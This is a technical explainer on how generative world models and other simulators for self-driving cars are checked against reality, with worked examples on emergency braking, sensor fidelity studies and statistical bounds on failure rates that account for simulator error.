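A *generative world model* produces new sensor data instead of redrawing a recording. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. Each run starts from one image and then repeats four steps:

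1. The driving system chooses a path.
2. Separate simulation software moves the car and updates a map, which shows lane lines and a box for each road user.
3. The world model takes the map, a text description of the weather and light, and a memory of the frames it has already produced. Starting from random noise, it removes the noise in a few steps until a short piece of video remains.
4. The driving system receives the video and chooses its next path.

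One program calculates the movement and another draws the pictures, so the two may not match. A text prompt for snow changes how the road looks, but the simulated car will still brake as if the road were dry unless someone also changes the road's grip in the physics software.

The map and the generated video can also disagree about which objects are present. If the world model fails to draw a cyclist who is on the map, the simulator may record a collision with a cyclist the car had no chance of detecting, which is a false alarm. If the video shows a cyclist who is not on the map, the car can drive through the cyclist and the simulator will not record a collision.

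NVIDIA's engineers encountered this mismatch when they edited unusual obstacles into the first image without adding boxes to the map. The resulting videos often had visual faults and inconsistent movement. The engineers then trained a variant with some boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone. An added animal now moves more naturally, but because it still has no box, a collision check based on the boxes would miss it, just as CARLA's detector missed some cyclists.

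*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured how well objects persist in videos generated by several research models. A tracking program trained on real data scored between 6.9% and 15.3% on these videos, compared with a reference ceiling of 36.3%. Objects that vanish or change shape between frames would lower the score, but so would objects that are hard to detect.

Generated data can also be inconsistent between sensors. A generated camera image might show a lorry 20 metres ahead while the generated lidar puts it at 25. A driving system that combines the two may then brake late, or respond to a conflict that real sensors would not produce. Liang and colleagues tested for a related problem by checking whether neighbouring cameras show the same thing where their views overlap. The best model scored 390 for matching points and the worst 186, against a ceiling of 571.

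### Drift and timing

A world model trains largely on real frames, but during a long run it must continue from frames it generated itself. *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on another driving world model, identifies this difference as a problem that remains even when the model generates frames strictly in order. A slightly bent lane line in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate.

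NVIDIA measured this drift by splitting 20-second runs into four parts and calculating the *Fréchet video distance* of each. This metric compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and a lower value means a closer match. The second version in the table had extra training guided by a model that used longer stretches of video.

| Version | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
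| Without the extra training | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| With the extra training | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The extra training helped, but the distance still nearly tripled over 20 seconds. NVIDIA reports that quality stays decent even after minutes. The figures don't show whether the decline would change how a car drives, but they suggest that a test result from the end of a run deserves less trust than one from the beginning.

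Generating video in pieces also slows the car's reactions. The four-camera version produces 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video, and the car follows its chosen path until the next piece begins. NVIDIA's driving system normally replans ten times a second, but the engineers slowed it to match the simulator. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7.4 metres in 533 milliseconds and 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. A simulated car may therefore hit a pedestrian whom the real one would have avoided.

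### Realistic images and wrong behaviour

World models compare best with reconstruction when the car leaves the recorded path. NVIDIA replayed the same paths in *OmniDreams* and in NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator, and grouped the videos by how far the path was, on average, from the original drive. The two simulators were comparable near the recorded path, but further away NuRec's Fréchet distance rose sharply while *OmniDreams*'s stayed much more stable.

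But the comparison used recorded videos in general, because no real video existed from the new positions. It shows that the output still resembled driving footage, not that it matched what was really there. If a hedge hid a side road from the original camera, reconstruction may leave a smear in its place, while a world model may generate a convincing garden wall. An engineer can at least tell from the smear that data is missing. NVIDIA has also trained a version of *OmniDreams* to clean up reconstructed images, which makes them more realistic but could remove such signs of missing data.

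Measures of image quality also give little weight to small objects. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers 600 pixels, or 0.07% of a frame in *OmniDreams*. If the pedestrian disappeared, an average over all pixels would barely change, even though the correct driving decision might be different.

Liang and colleagues found that generated videos were much better at looking right than at supporting driving. They gave the videos to driving planners trained on real data. In open-loop tests, five models scored between 71% and 79% on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. In closed-loop tests, the car completed only 7% to 14% of its route on average, and it often collided or drifted off the road.

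The results include no closed-loop figure for the planner with real or conventionally simulated images, so the planner itself may have caused some of those failures. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. A safety test that used the older models would mostly have produced failures, so the more immediate problem would have been false alarms.

Liang and colleagues also had ten people rate generated videos on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenDWM got the highest rating for realism, 2.76. A detector trained on real data scored 22.0% on OpenDWM's videos but 33.2% on those of DiST-4D, which people rated as less realistic. A developer who chose between the two simulators by how realistic their videos looked would have picked the worse one for testing the detector.

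The same people gave the best model only 2.58 for physical plausibility, marking videos down when objects suddenly changed position or passed through each other. Such faults are more likely on unusual paths, and a driving system under test may choose a manoeuvre that no recorded driver attempted. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that checks whether a requested path is feasible, and reports more consistent physics as a result. Developers would need to record any path that such a model alters, because the video could show a safer manoeuvre than the one the driving system chose.

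A more direct test compares how a driving system responds to real and generated versions of the same scene. *Drive&Gen* (2025) generates videos with the same traffic layout and conditions as real ones, then measures how much a planner's responses differ. The method needs a real video for comparison, so it works only for situations that somebody has recorded.

NVIDIA's own closed-loop comparison used 501 recorded scenes and four driving systems. Each system drove for 20 seconds per scene, once with images from NuRec and once with images from *OmniDreams*. Both simulators ranked the four systems in the same order by their total rate of collisions and road departures. NVIDIA concludes that *OmniDreams* is a faithful proxy for the real world.

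The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Three of the four systems were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their ranking was easy to predict. NVIDIA had built the fourth, which ranked best, from *OmniDreams*. The comparison was also between two simulators. NVIDIA justifies treating NuRec as a stand-in for reality by counting incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, but Jannussi and colleagues' car drove differently in a reconstruction even though it followed the same street. The 4-metre rule also excludes large departures from the path, where developers most need a world model.

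### Learned road users

The simplest virtual driver repeats a recorded path. If the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind will run into it. In NVIDIA's tests of its Alpamayo 1.5 driving system, 6.9% of runs had a collision and 5.3% had a rear collision. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes other vehicles' paths as fixed in advance, for example from recordings, so some of these crashes may have been artifacts of the simulation.

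Simulated road users controlled by learned models are supposed to react to the traffic around them. In the most common method, *imitation learning*, a network learns from recordings to predict a person's next movement from the road layout and everyone's recent positions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that they can behave unrealistically once a simulation departs from the recorded scenarios. For example, if a robotaxi stops abruptly for a plastic bag, the virtual driver behind it may face a situation absent from its training data.

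The survey also lists *causal confusion*, in which a network relies on something that accompanies an action rather than on its cause. A driver slowing for a pedestrian was usually already slowing a moment earlier, so a network can predict most of these recordings by continuing the vehicle's previous motion, without learning to start braking when someone steps out.

Learned simulators reproduce rare conflicts worst because these conflicts hardly affect the training score. Suppose that drivers give way in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded encounters at a junction. A model that predicts drivers will always give way is right 99.9% of the time, but it never tests the robotaxi against a driver who pulls out. The survey notes that good examples of human behaviour are usually unavailable for the rare cases that matter most in safety testing. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for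 autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also finds that earlier learned models were built with little attention to realism in dangerous interactions.

Some researchers therefore use crash data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates collisions and compares them with real crash statistics. CrashSim matched the real mix of crash types more closely than the other methods tested, and it reproduced the real pattern in which frontal impacts predominate when the tested car is at fault. Real crash data also guides the generator, so some of this agreement may be built in. Even with a realistic share of junction crashes, the virtual drivers may brake or swerve unrealistically in the final second, and their behavior then can decide whether a crash was avoidable.

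### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model for testing and training its robotaxis. It is based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that Waymo's sensors would record.

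Engineers can control a simulation by setting the car's driving actions, changing the layout of the road and its users, or writing instructions, such as a change of weather. They can also supply a dashcam or phone video, which the model converts into camera and lidar data for a Waymo car in the same place.

Waymo claims that the model stays realistic and consistent on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, and that a more efficient version can run longer scenes with far less computing while remaining highly realistic. NVIDIA's experience suggests that the second claim needs figures. When its engineers switched to a faster component for producing final images, the Fréchet distance on a standard set of clips worsened from 24.8 to 45.4. A developer who checks the slow version but runs most tests on the fast one is relying on an unchecked simulator for those tests.

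The announcement contains many example videos but no such figures. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Waymo may have internal results, but outsiders cannot use them to judge the model.

Waymo then had two recalls within a few months. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected possibly impassable water and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

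In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the car gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone.

A recall does not show that simulation was at fault, and nothing published so far appears to link either defect to a simulation error. Waymo's February examples included a flooded cul-de-sac, but they do not show whether its engineers had tested floods on faster roads, or what the results were. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a column by a Chinese outlet, also argues against treating the recalls simply as a flaw in world models. It notes that failing to recognise a closed road and misjudging which risk matters most are different faults, even if the car ends up in the same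 place.

### Events that nobody has recorded

Developers most want world models to simulate events missing from their recordings, but these are the events for which they have the least real data to check the results against. NVIDIA could set aside 5,000 evaluation clips that included snow, fog, pushchairs, railway crossings and accident scenes because its cars had recorded all of these. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* offers example images instead of measurements for uncommon animals and oversized obstacles.

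Example scenes are weak evidence that a world model is accurate. In a flood, for instance, water 10 centimetres deep can look much like water 60 centimetres deep, but a car may get through the first and lose control in the second. A world model can generate either scene without reliably representing the depth. The generated lidar may also show a solid road where real lidar would get no reading, and the simulated car may then behave differently from the real one. An engineer who has never recorded a flood with that lidar cannot tell by looking whether the generated data is right.

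Waymo replies that a world model need not depend on the fleet's own experience. It says most simulation models in the industry train only on data from their developer's cars, while Genie 3 draws on a much wider range of videos. This is a good argument for the model's ability to show what rare things look like, since people have filmed plenty of floods and elephants. It is weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar readings. The model has to generate them from what it learned in scenes where Waymo had both video and lidar data, and how well it does so for an elephant is unknown.

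Wayve, a British developer of driving AI, designed GAIA-3, a world model with 15 billion parameters, for validation. It argues that such models are needed because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce, and test tracks cannot capture the complexity of real roads (James, 2025). That is a strong reason to use world models to look for faults, but it does not make a pass in simulation more reliable.

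Developers can also build simulations from real footage. Waymo says that converting dashcam videos gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because the simulation is based on a real event. The Chinese column similarly suggests recreating failures on the road. After a car wrongly enters a construction zone, for example, a developer could simulate the event with different speeds, cone positions and nearby vehicles, then test the repaired software on every version.

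Real footage supplies the camera's view, but the model still has to generate the lidar readings and everything that happens after the simulated car departs from the recorded drive. Waymo could check the generated lidar by mounting a dashcam on one of its own cars, converting the video into a simulation, and comparing the result with the real lidar readings from the same drive. This would work for an ordinary street or a heavy rainstorm, but not for a tornado, because the car has to drive through the scene.

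## How a simulator is checked against reality

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with physical measurements and deciding whether the difference is small enough for the intended use. *Fidelity* is how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of the real thing, and different uses need different properties. *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods* (Freyer and Düser, 2023) points out that a test of a car's strategic planning can work with simple graphics but needs a good traffic model.

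### The procedure, applied to emergency braking

Suppose a developer wants to use a simulator to test automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when there is an obstacle ahead. The developer first writes down what the simulator will help decide, which here is whether a car travelling at up to 50 km/h stops in time for an adult standing in the road, in daylight, on dry or wet asphalt.

The next step is to list the quantities that could change the answer. If the system recognises the pedestrian at a distance D, the gap left when the car has stopped is

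g = D − vt − v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration. At a given speed, the simulator therefore has to get D, t and a right. The colour of the buildings matters only if it changes D.

The developer then sets tolerances. Assume that the simulated gap may be up to 2 metres too large, because the developer will repeat on a track every simulated test that ends with less than 2 metres to spare. If the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the following tolerances are tight enough at 50 km/h:

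| Quantity | Tolerance | Effect on the gap at 50 km/h | Effect on the gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition distance | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| Deceleration | 0.3 m/s² | 0.6 m | 2.5 m |
| All three errors in the car's favour | – | 1.9 m | 4.2 m |

At 100 km/h the same tolerances would allow an error of more than 4 metres, so a simulator that passed this check would not be good enough for motorway tests.

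The developer then measures D, t and a on the real car, and also measures the gap itself in paired tests, because the formula may leave something out. The real and simulated versions of each test have to match closely. Otherwise, a difference in the result might only mean that another car arrived half a second late. *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, describes one way to match them. A time-based trigger starts the vehicles on the proving ground together, and the simulation then replays the recorded paths of the other vehicles.

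Real tests also differ from each other. If ten real stops from the same speed vary by a metre, a half-metre difference between the simulator and one of those stops is weak evidence that the simulator is wrong. Comparing the real runs with each other shows how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect simulator.

The final comparison needs measurements that the developer did not use for calibration. A simulator adjusted to match ten stops will usually match those ten, even if it cannot predict an eleventh. It also helps to set the tolerances before seeing the results, because developers may be tempted to widen a tolerance that the simulator has just missed.

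If the simulator passes, the developer records its validity domain: adult pedestrians, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight, the road surfaces and tyres used in the tests, and the versions of the simulator and the car's software. Freyer and Düser recommend storing the exact models, tool versions, inputs and results so engineers can recheck old results when a model changes.

They also describe an organisational problem. One simulation engineer used to build the models, run them and evaluate the results, and knew where the models were valid. Today, specialists build and validate the parts separately, other people assemble them, and each person knows the limits of only their own part. The tyre specialist may know that the tyre model is wrong below 5 degrees Celsius, while the engineer running winter tests does not. The developer therefore has to validate the assembled simulator as well as its parts.

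### Levels of comparison

Engineers can compare a simulated test with a real one at several points between the sensor and the final result.

| Level | What to compare in the braking test | How agreement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Camera pixels, lidar or radar points | A small difference in the image may still hide the pedestrian from the network |
| AI output | When and where the system reports a pedestrian | The real brakes may respond later than the simulated ones |
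| Vehicle motion | Speed and position over time | A few centimetres can decide whether the car touches the pedestrian |
| Safety outcome | Collision or no collision, and the gap left | Two errors may cancel at this speed but not at another |

Even at a single level, the choice of metric matters. One way to compare radar data is to take each of the M real detections x, find the nearest simulated detection y, and average the distances:

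D(X, Y) = (1/M) Σ min |x − y|

One way to check a simulated radar is to measure the distance from each real detection to the nearest simulated one. This distance is zero if the simulation reproduces every real detection, even if it also adds a lorry that isn't there. Measuring from each simulated detection to the nearest real one would reveal the extra lorry. In *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) therefore measure in both directions and use the larger distance.

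One study compared three radar models with a real radar as a car drove a figure of eight in front of it. The first was an ideal model that detected the car without measurement errors whenever it was in range. The second was trained on real data to generate detections, and the third traced the paths of radio waves. A tracking program then used each set of detections to estimate the car's position.

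The ideal model, which leaves out sensor errors, produced the most realistic track. The wave-tracing model put too many detections on the visible edge of the car, which shifted the car's estimated position. An engineer who compared only the tracks would have chosen the ideal model, and could not have used it to test how the tracker copes with sensor errors. Ngo and colleagues therefore score the detections and the tracks separately before averaging everything into one overall gap. The separate scores are more useful for a safety decision because an average can hide a serious error at one level.

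### A camera test in fog

Averages can also hide errors in the AI's output. *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Reway, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a neural network that marks the part of a camera image where a car can safely drive. The researchers parked a car in an indoor test hall, facing an oncoming car and a dummy cyclist with a bicycle, and built the same scene in CarMaker, a commercial simulator. The hall could produce daylight, near-darkness and fog with 20 metres of visibility.

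For each condition, they calculated the share of free pixels and the share of occupied pixels that the network marked correctly. The table gives the percentage difference between the simulated and real scores.

| | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space correctly marked | 5.9% | 8.6% | 335% |
| Occupied space correctly marked | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

Reway and colleagues conclude that the simulation gave valid results by day and night but not in fog, because its fog model lacked the physical parameters that define real fog. However, the size of the fog error seems inconsistent with their explanation of it. They attribute the error to some simulated frames in which the network found no free space, which would lower the simulated score. But they say they used the real score as the reference, and a simulated score below the real one cannot differ from it by more than 100%. The reported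 error indicates severe disagreement but is not a reliable measure of its size.

The closest match in the table, 0.6%, also comes from fog. In fog the network marked much less of the scene as free, in both the hall and the simulator. A network that treats almost everything as occupied will get nearly all the occupied pixels right, so this score would be similar in both settings even if the simulated fog were badly wrong.

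The example images show important differences between simulation and reality, despite good daytime and night-time scores. By day, the network recognised the real dummy cyclist but missed the virtual one, and it reported a nonexistent vehicle on the kerb. At night, it did not perceive the virtual cyclist at all. As with generated video, a missing person barely changes an average over the whole image. For emergency braking, the cyclist matters far more than the exact edge of the road. This simulator would probably also have raised false alarms.

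The experiment covered one scene with a stationary car, so it cannot show how the errors would affect driving. *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to a mass-produced object detector, adding rain and a second simulator.

### Vehicle models on a racetrack

Engineers have to decide how much mechanical detail a simulator needs to model vehicle motion. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) studied this with a driverless race car that had reached 267 km/h on the Monza circuit in June 2023. They ran the same control software on the same planned path in simulation and compared how far the real and simulated cars strayed from it. They simulated the lap 30 times with each of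 eight vehicle models.

The most detailed model predicted the car's largest deviation to within about 0.1 metres on average. Removing the delay in the steering and other controls made little difference. A model that ignored how weight shifts between the wheels was off by about 0.2 metres. Models with altered tyre behaviour and a simple bicycle model like the one in *SimFusion* were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%.

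Every model except one with 10% less tyre grip tended to underestimate the real car's deviation. These errors make the controller look better than it is, which leads to false confidence.

The 0.1-metre figure has two limitations. The real measurement came from a single lap, and a gust of wind or dirt on the road may have affected it. The team also lacked data on the tyres and suspension, so they adjusted those parameters until the simulated car behaved like the recorded one, which partly explains the close match. A lap on another circuit would have been a stronger test.

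The ranking of the models also depended on the metric. When Sagmeister and colleagues compared deviations along the whole lap, the model that ignored weight shift did about 9% better on average than the detailed one, but it was worse at predicting the largest deviation. The largest deviation matters more for a car that must stay between two barriers.

They then simulated the lap at other speeds. Near the car's cornering limit, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the whole-lap measure over 18 times as much as any simplification of the model. This measure squares the differences, so the effect on the car's path was roughly four times as large. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to measure the tyres than to model the suspension in more detail.

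In gentle driving, however, the model with less grip matched the detailed one most closely. Months of ordinary driving could therefore fail to reveal that a simulator has the wrong grip. The error would appear in an emergency stop or swerve, so the validation tests have to include hard braking and sharp turns.

### What published studies measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies for their mapping. About 76% of these studies try to reduce the reality gap, and 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but most of the checks cover only part of the route from sensor to safety outcome.

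The metrics fall into four main families. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used metrics from at least two families, nine used three or more, and three used all four.

Using all four would still not show that an error at one level caused a different result at the next. A study might report that its virtual camera images are too bright and that its simulated car crashes too often, without showing that the brightness caused the crashes. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies established such a link. They recommend experiments that vary one discrepancy at a time, and then several together, to see which change the test verdict. In their small-car experiments, for example, the large steering error mattered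 less than the unrealistically clean lidar data.

Other researchers often cannot check the published comparisons either. Of the 235 studies, 188 (80%) listed no public code, data or other test material.

### How practitioners judge fidelity

Companies do much of this work in private. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for about an hour each. They recruited seven through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests. The interviews help identify problems but cannot show how common they are.

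The practitioners thought that the fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, which depends on lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, all of which are expensive or difficult to reproduce accurately. One interviewee pointed out that the realism of complex sensor data, such as images and lidar points, is especially hard to judge.

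Another paper described a gap that comes from the neural network rather than the virtual world. Engineers usually develop a network on powerful computers, then convert and compress it to run on the smaller computer in the car. The converted network may respond more slowly or give different answers. If a developer tests the original network in simulation and the converted one on the track, this difference gets mixed with the simulator's errors. The developer can separate them by running the converted network in both.

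Song and colleagues found that companies had practical ways to narrow these gaps, such as generating more realistic images and retesting after conversion. The interviewees reported no established way to tell when the tested scenarios were realistic or comprehensive enough, and said they relied partly on engineering experience to decide when testing was sufficient. Relying on experience may be reasonable for a familiar braking system, but experience is a weaker guide to a new neural network in conditions where nobody has driven it.

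### Interpolation and extrapolation

Engineers *interpolate* when they use a simulator between conditions they have checked, and *extrapolate* when they use it beyond those conditions. If real braking tests at 30 and 50 km/h match the simulator, they are good evidence for its results at 40 km/h but much weaker evidence for its results at 100 km/h.

Interpolation can also fail if something changes abruptly between the tested points. For example, tyres may grip well on a damp road but lose contact with the surface once the water is deep enough. A simulator can be wrong about a combination of conditions even if engineers have checked each one separately. If they have checked it in daytime rain and on dry nights, it may still be wrong on a rainy night, when headlights reflect off the wet road.

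Testing every combination of conditions on a track soon becomes impractical. Four speeds, three road surfaces, three kinds of light and four kinds of pedestrian give 144 combinations, so running each five times would take 720 runs. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run on their track, and at that rate 720 runs would take 120 to 180 hours. Adding three levels of fog would triple the time.

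The most dangerous events are the main reason for using simulation, but they are also the events with the fewest physical tests. A test team can drive a car towards a soft dummy at 50 km/h, but cannot send a child into its path or stage a motorway pile-up in fog. The validity domain therefore tends to cover ordinary conditions, and many of the most important simulated tests fall outside it.

The racetrack study had the same problem. Sagmeister and colleagues had no real laps at the altered speeds, so they used their most detailed model as the reference. Their results show how the models differ from each other near the limit, but they would not reveal an error that all the models shared.

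Extrapolation is easier to defend when a physical law supports it. On a dry road, braking distance should grow roughly with the square of the speed, so a developer can use tests at 30, 50 and 70 km/h to predict the braking distance at 90 km/h, then check the prediction with a few real stops. If the simulator's error grows steadily with speed, the developer can also allow a larger margin at higher speeds. There is no comparable law for predicting how far away a neural network will recognise a pedestrian in denser fog. Extrapolating a perception test is therefore much riskier than extrapolating a braking test, even when both simulations matched reality equally well in the original tests.

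### Physical evidence for dangerous events

Developers have several ways to get some physical evidence about events that they cannot safely stage in full.

Engineers can test components separately. A brake rig can run hotter than any road test would allow, and a test chamber can produce fog, rain or spray in front of a real camera. Three of the 235 mapped studies used such chambers. These tests can supply the recognition distance, delay and deceleration for the braking formula in conditions too dangerous to drive in. But they can miss interactions between components. For example, when a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera's view changes, which neither the brake rig nor the fog chamber would show. Lambertenghi and colleagues give timing, correlated errors and feedback as reasons accurate components may not make an accurate system.

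Scaled vehicles let developers stage real crashes cheaply, but not everything shrinks in proportion. Suppose a one-sixteenth-scale car can brake with the same deceleration as a real car. To stop in one-sixteenth of the distance, it has to travel at a quarter of the speed, because braking distance depends on the speed squared. Everything then happens in a quarter of the time, so a 0.1-second delay in the small car's computer is equivalent to 0.4 seconds in a full-size car. The small car's camera is also much closer to the ground and sees obstacles from a different angle. Nine of the mapped studies used small vehicles or robots, but only one investigated whether they are a suitable substitute for full-size cars.

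In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian on an empty track. This provides evidence about the tyres, the brakes and much of the delay, at speeds and distances too dangerous to test with a real pedestrian. But if the car's software receives simulated images, the test provides little evidence about whether those images are accurate. In the small-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulated images led to the same false alarms with a physical car as in pure simulation. Mixed reality avoided these false alarms, though the virtual objects it adds are still simulated.

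In crash reconstruction, engineers recreate a recorded crash in the simulator and check whether the simulated vehicles move and collide as the real ones did. This can extend the evidence to speeds and impacts that no test track would allow. Thirteen of the mapped studies dealt with the validity of simulated crashes.

Simulators can be checked against real crashes, but crash records are often incomplete. For example, 30-metre skid marks fit a car that braked to a stop from 74 km/h at 7 metres per second squared, or from 62 km/h at 5. An engineer who knows neither the speed nor the grip can choose values that make the simulation match, even if its tyre model is wrong. Crashes in which the car recorded its own speed and braking are much better evidence, especially if the engineer sets the remaining values before running the simulation. Even then, a crash between human drivers can help validate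 the simulated tyres and impacts, but not the simulated images given to an automated car's perception system.

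## What simulator error does to a claimed failure rate

Developers also use simulated tests to claim a failure rate. If a car passes 10 million simulated pedestrian encounters, its developer might claim that it fails in fewer than one in three million. That may be true in simulation, but whether it is true of the real car depends on the simulator's errors, which more runs do not reduce.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use:

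failure probability = Σ (frequency of scenario x in real use) × (1 if the car fails in x, 0 if it passes)

The frequencies make up the *operational profile*, which adds to the operational design domain how often the car meets each condition.

Passing many tests does not give a failure rate unless the developer knows how the tests relate to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults like these could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

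### Sampling error and systematic error

*Sampling error* arises because a test programme includes only some of the possible scenarios, which may by chance be easier or harder than average. More runs reduce this error, but they don't change *systematic error*, which comes from the simulator itself.

Suppose a car fails in 10 of every 10,000 real encounters, but in only 1 of every 10,000 simulated ones because the virtual brakes are too strong.

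| Simulated runs | Expected failures | Typical 95% interval, per 10,000 | Real rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 10 |

A longer test in an inaccurate simulator gives a more precise estimate of the simulated failure rate, but it doesn't bring that rate closer to the real one. An engineer who sees only the narrow confidence interval may take it as a sign of accuracy.

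When there are no failures at all, Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles also gives an upper limit on the failure rate in simulated runs. If the probability p of a failure in each run is small, the formula simplifies to

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

So n independent runs without failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Ten million clean simulated runs give a bound of 0.0000003.

The runs have to be independent. Repeating one scenario a thousand times in a deterministic simulator counts as one run, because the result cannot change.

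### A bound that includes the simulator's error

In every real failure, the simulator would have shown either a failure or a pass. Therefore

P(real failure) = P(fails in both) + P(passes in simulation, fails in reality)

The car cannot fail in both more often than it fails in simulation, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(passes in simulation, fails in reality)

The last term is the rate of false confidence, and developers can measure it only with paired tests. Suppose a developer has 10 million clean simulated runs and 1,000 paired tests without a case of false confidence. The 3/n rule gives 0.0000003 for the first term and 0.003 for the second:

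0.0000003 + 0.003 = 0.0030003

Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 10%. The developer can therefore claim, with at least 90% confidence, that the car fails in no more than about 3 of every 1,000 encounters. This limit is 10,000 times the bound from simulation alone, and another billion simulated runs would not lower it noticeably.

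In this case the simulation adds nothing. If the car passed all 1,000 paired tests in simulation and none was a case of false confidence, it also passed all 1,000 physically. The physical results alone therefore give the same bound of 0.003, but with 95% confidence instead of 90%.

Simulation is more useful when the car sometimes fails and the simulator predicts the failures. Suppose the car fails 10 of the 1,000 physical tests and the simulator predicted all 10. The physical results alone give an upper bound of about 0.017 on the failure rate. If millions of simulated runs give a failure rate of 0.010, the combined bound is 0.013, at slightly lower confidence. The tighter bound could help a developer assess an early version, but a car with that failure rate would not be ready for release.

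The developer would need 3 million clean paired tests to reduce the false-confidence term to one in a million. At 10 minutes per test, this would take 57 years on a single track running day and night.

The bound also assumes that the simulated runs and the paired tests both represent real use, which published paired tests rarely do. Fremont and colleagues chose five tests that had passed in simulation and ran them repeatedly on a track, where one of the 15 runs failed. Even if those had been 15 independent random tests, the true rate of wrong passes could have been as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Because they were repeats of five chosen tests, they are even weaker evidence about ordinary driving.

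A gap in the paired tests also weakens the bound. Suppose 1% of real encounters happen on rainy nights, outside the simulator's validity domain, and the developer has no paired tests for them. The existing evidence would not rule out a car that fails in all of these, so the bound rises to

0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 ≈ 0.013

The car is probably much better than that, but the developer needs some other evidence to show it.

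### Importance sampling

Random tests contain few dangerous scenarios, so developers often run these more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. This is called *importance sampling*. If scenario x has frequency p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test programme, the estimate from n runs is

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A failure in a scenario that the developer tests 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

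Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. The car hits the child in a tenth of these cases and never fails otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million. A million random runs would produce about one failure. If the developer instead makes half of just 1,000 runs include such a child, about 50 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, which gives

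50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, with a sampling error of only about 14%.

If children actually run out in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the developer has given every failure a tenth of its proper weight, so the estimate is ten times too low. The 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3 failures per million encounters, while the real rate is 10 per million. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

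Simulator errors can multiply. Suppose a child steps in front of the car a tenth as often in simulation as in reality, and an error in the simulated brakes means the car hits the child in 1% of those cases instead of 10%. The estimated collision rate would then be 100 times too low. Importance sampling concentrates testing on rare events, and developers have the least data on how often these events occur and how accurately the simulator models them.

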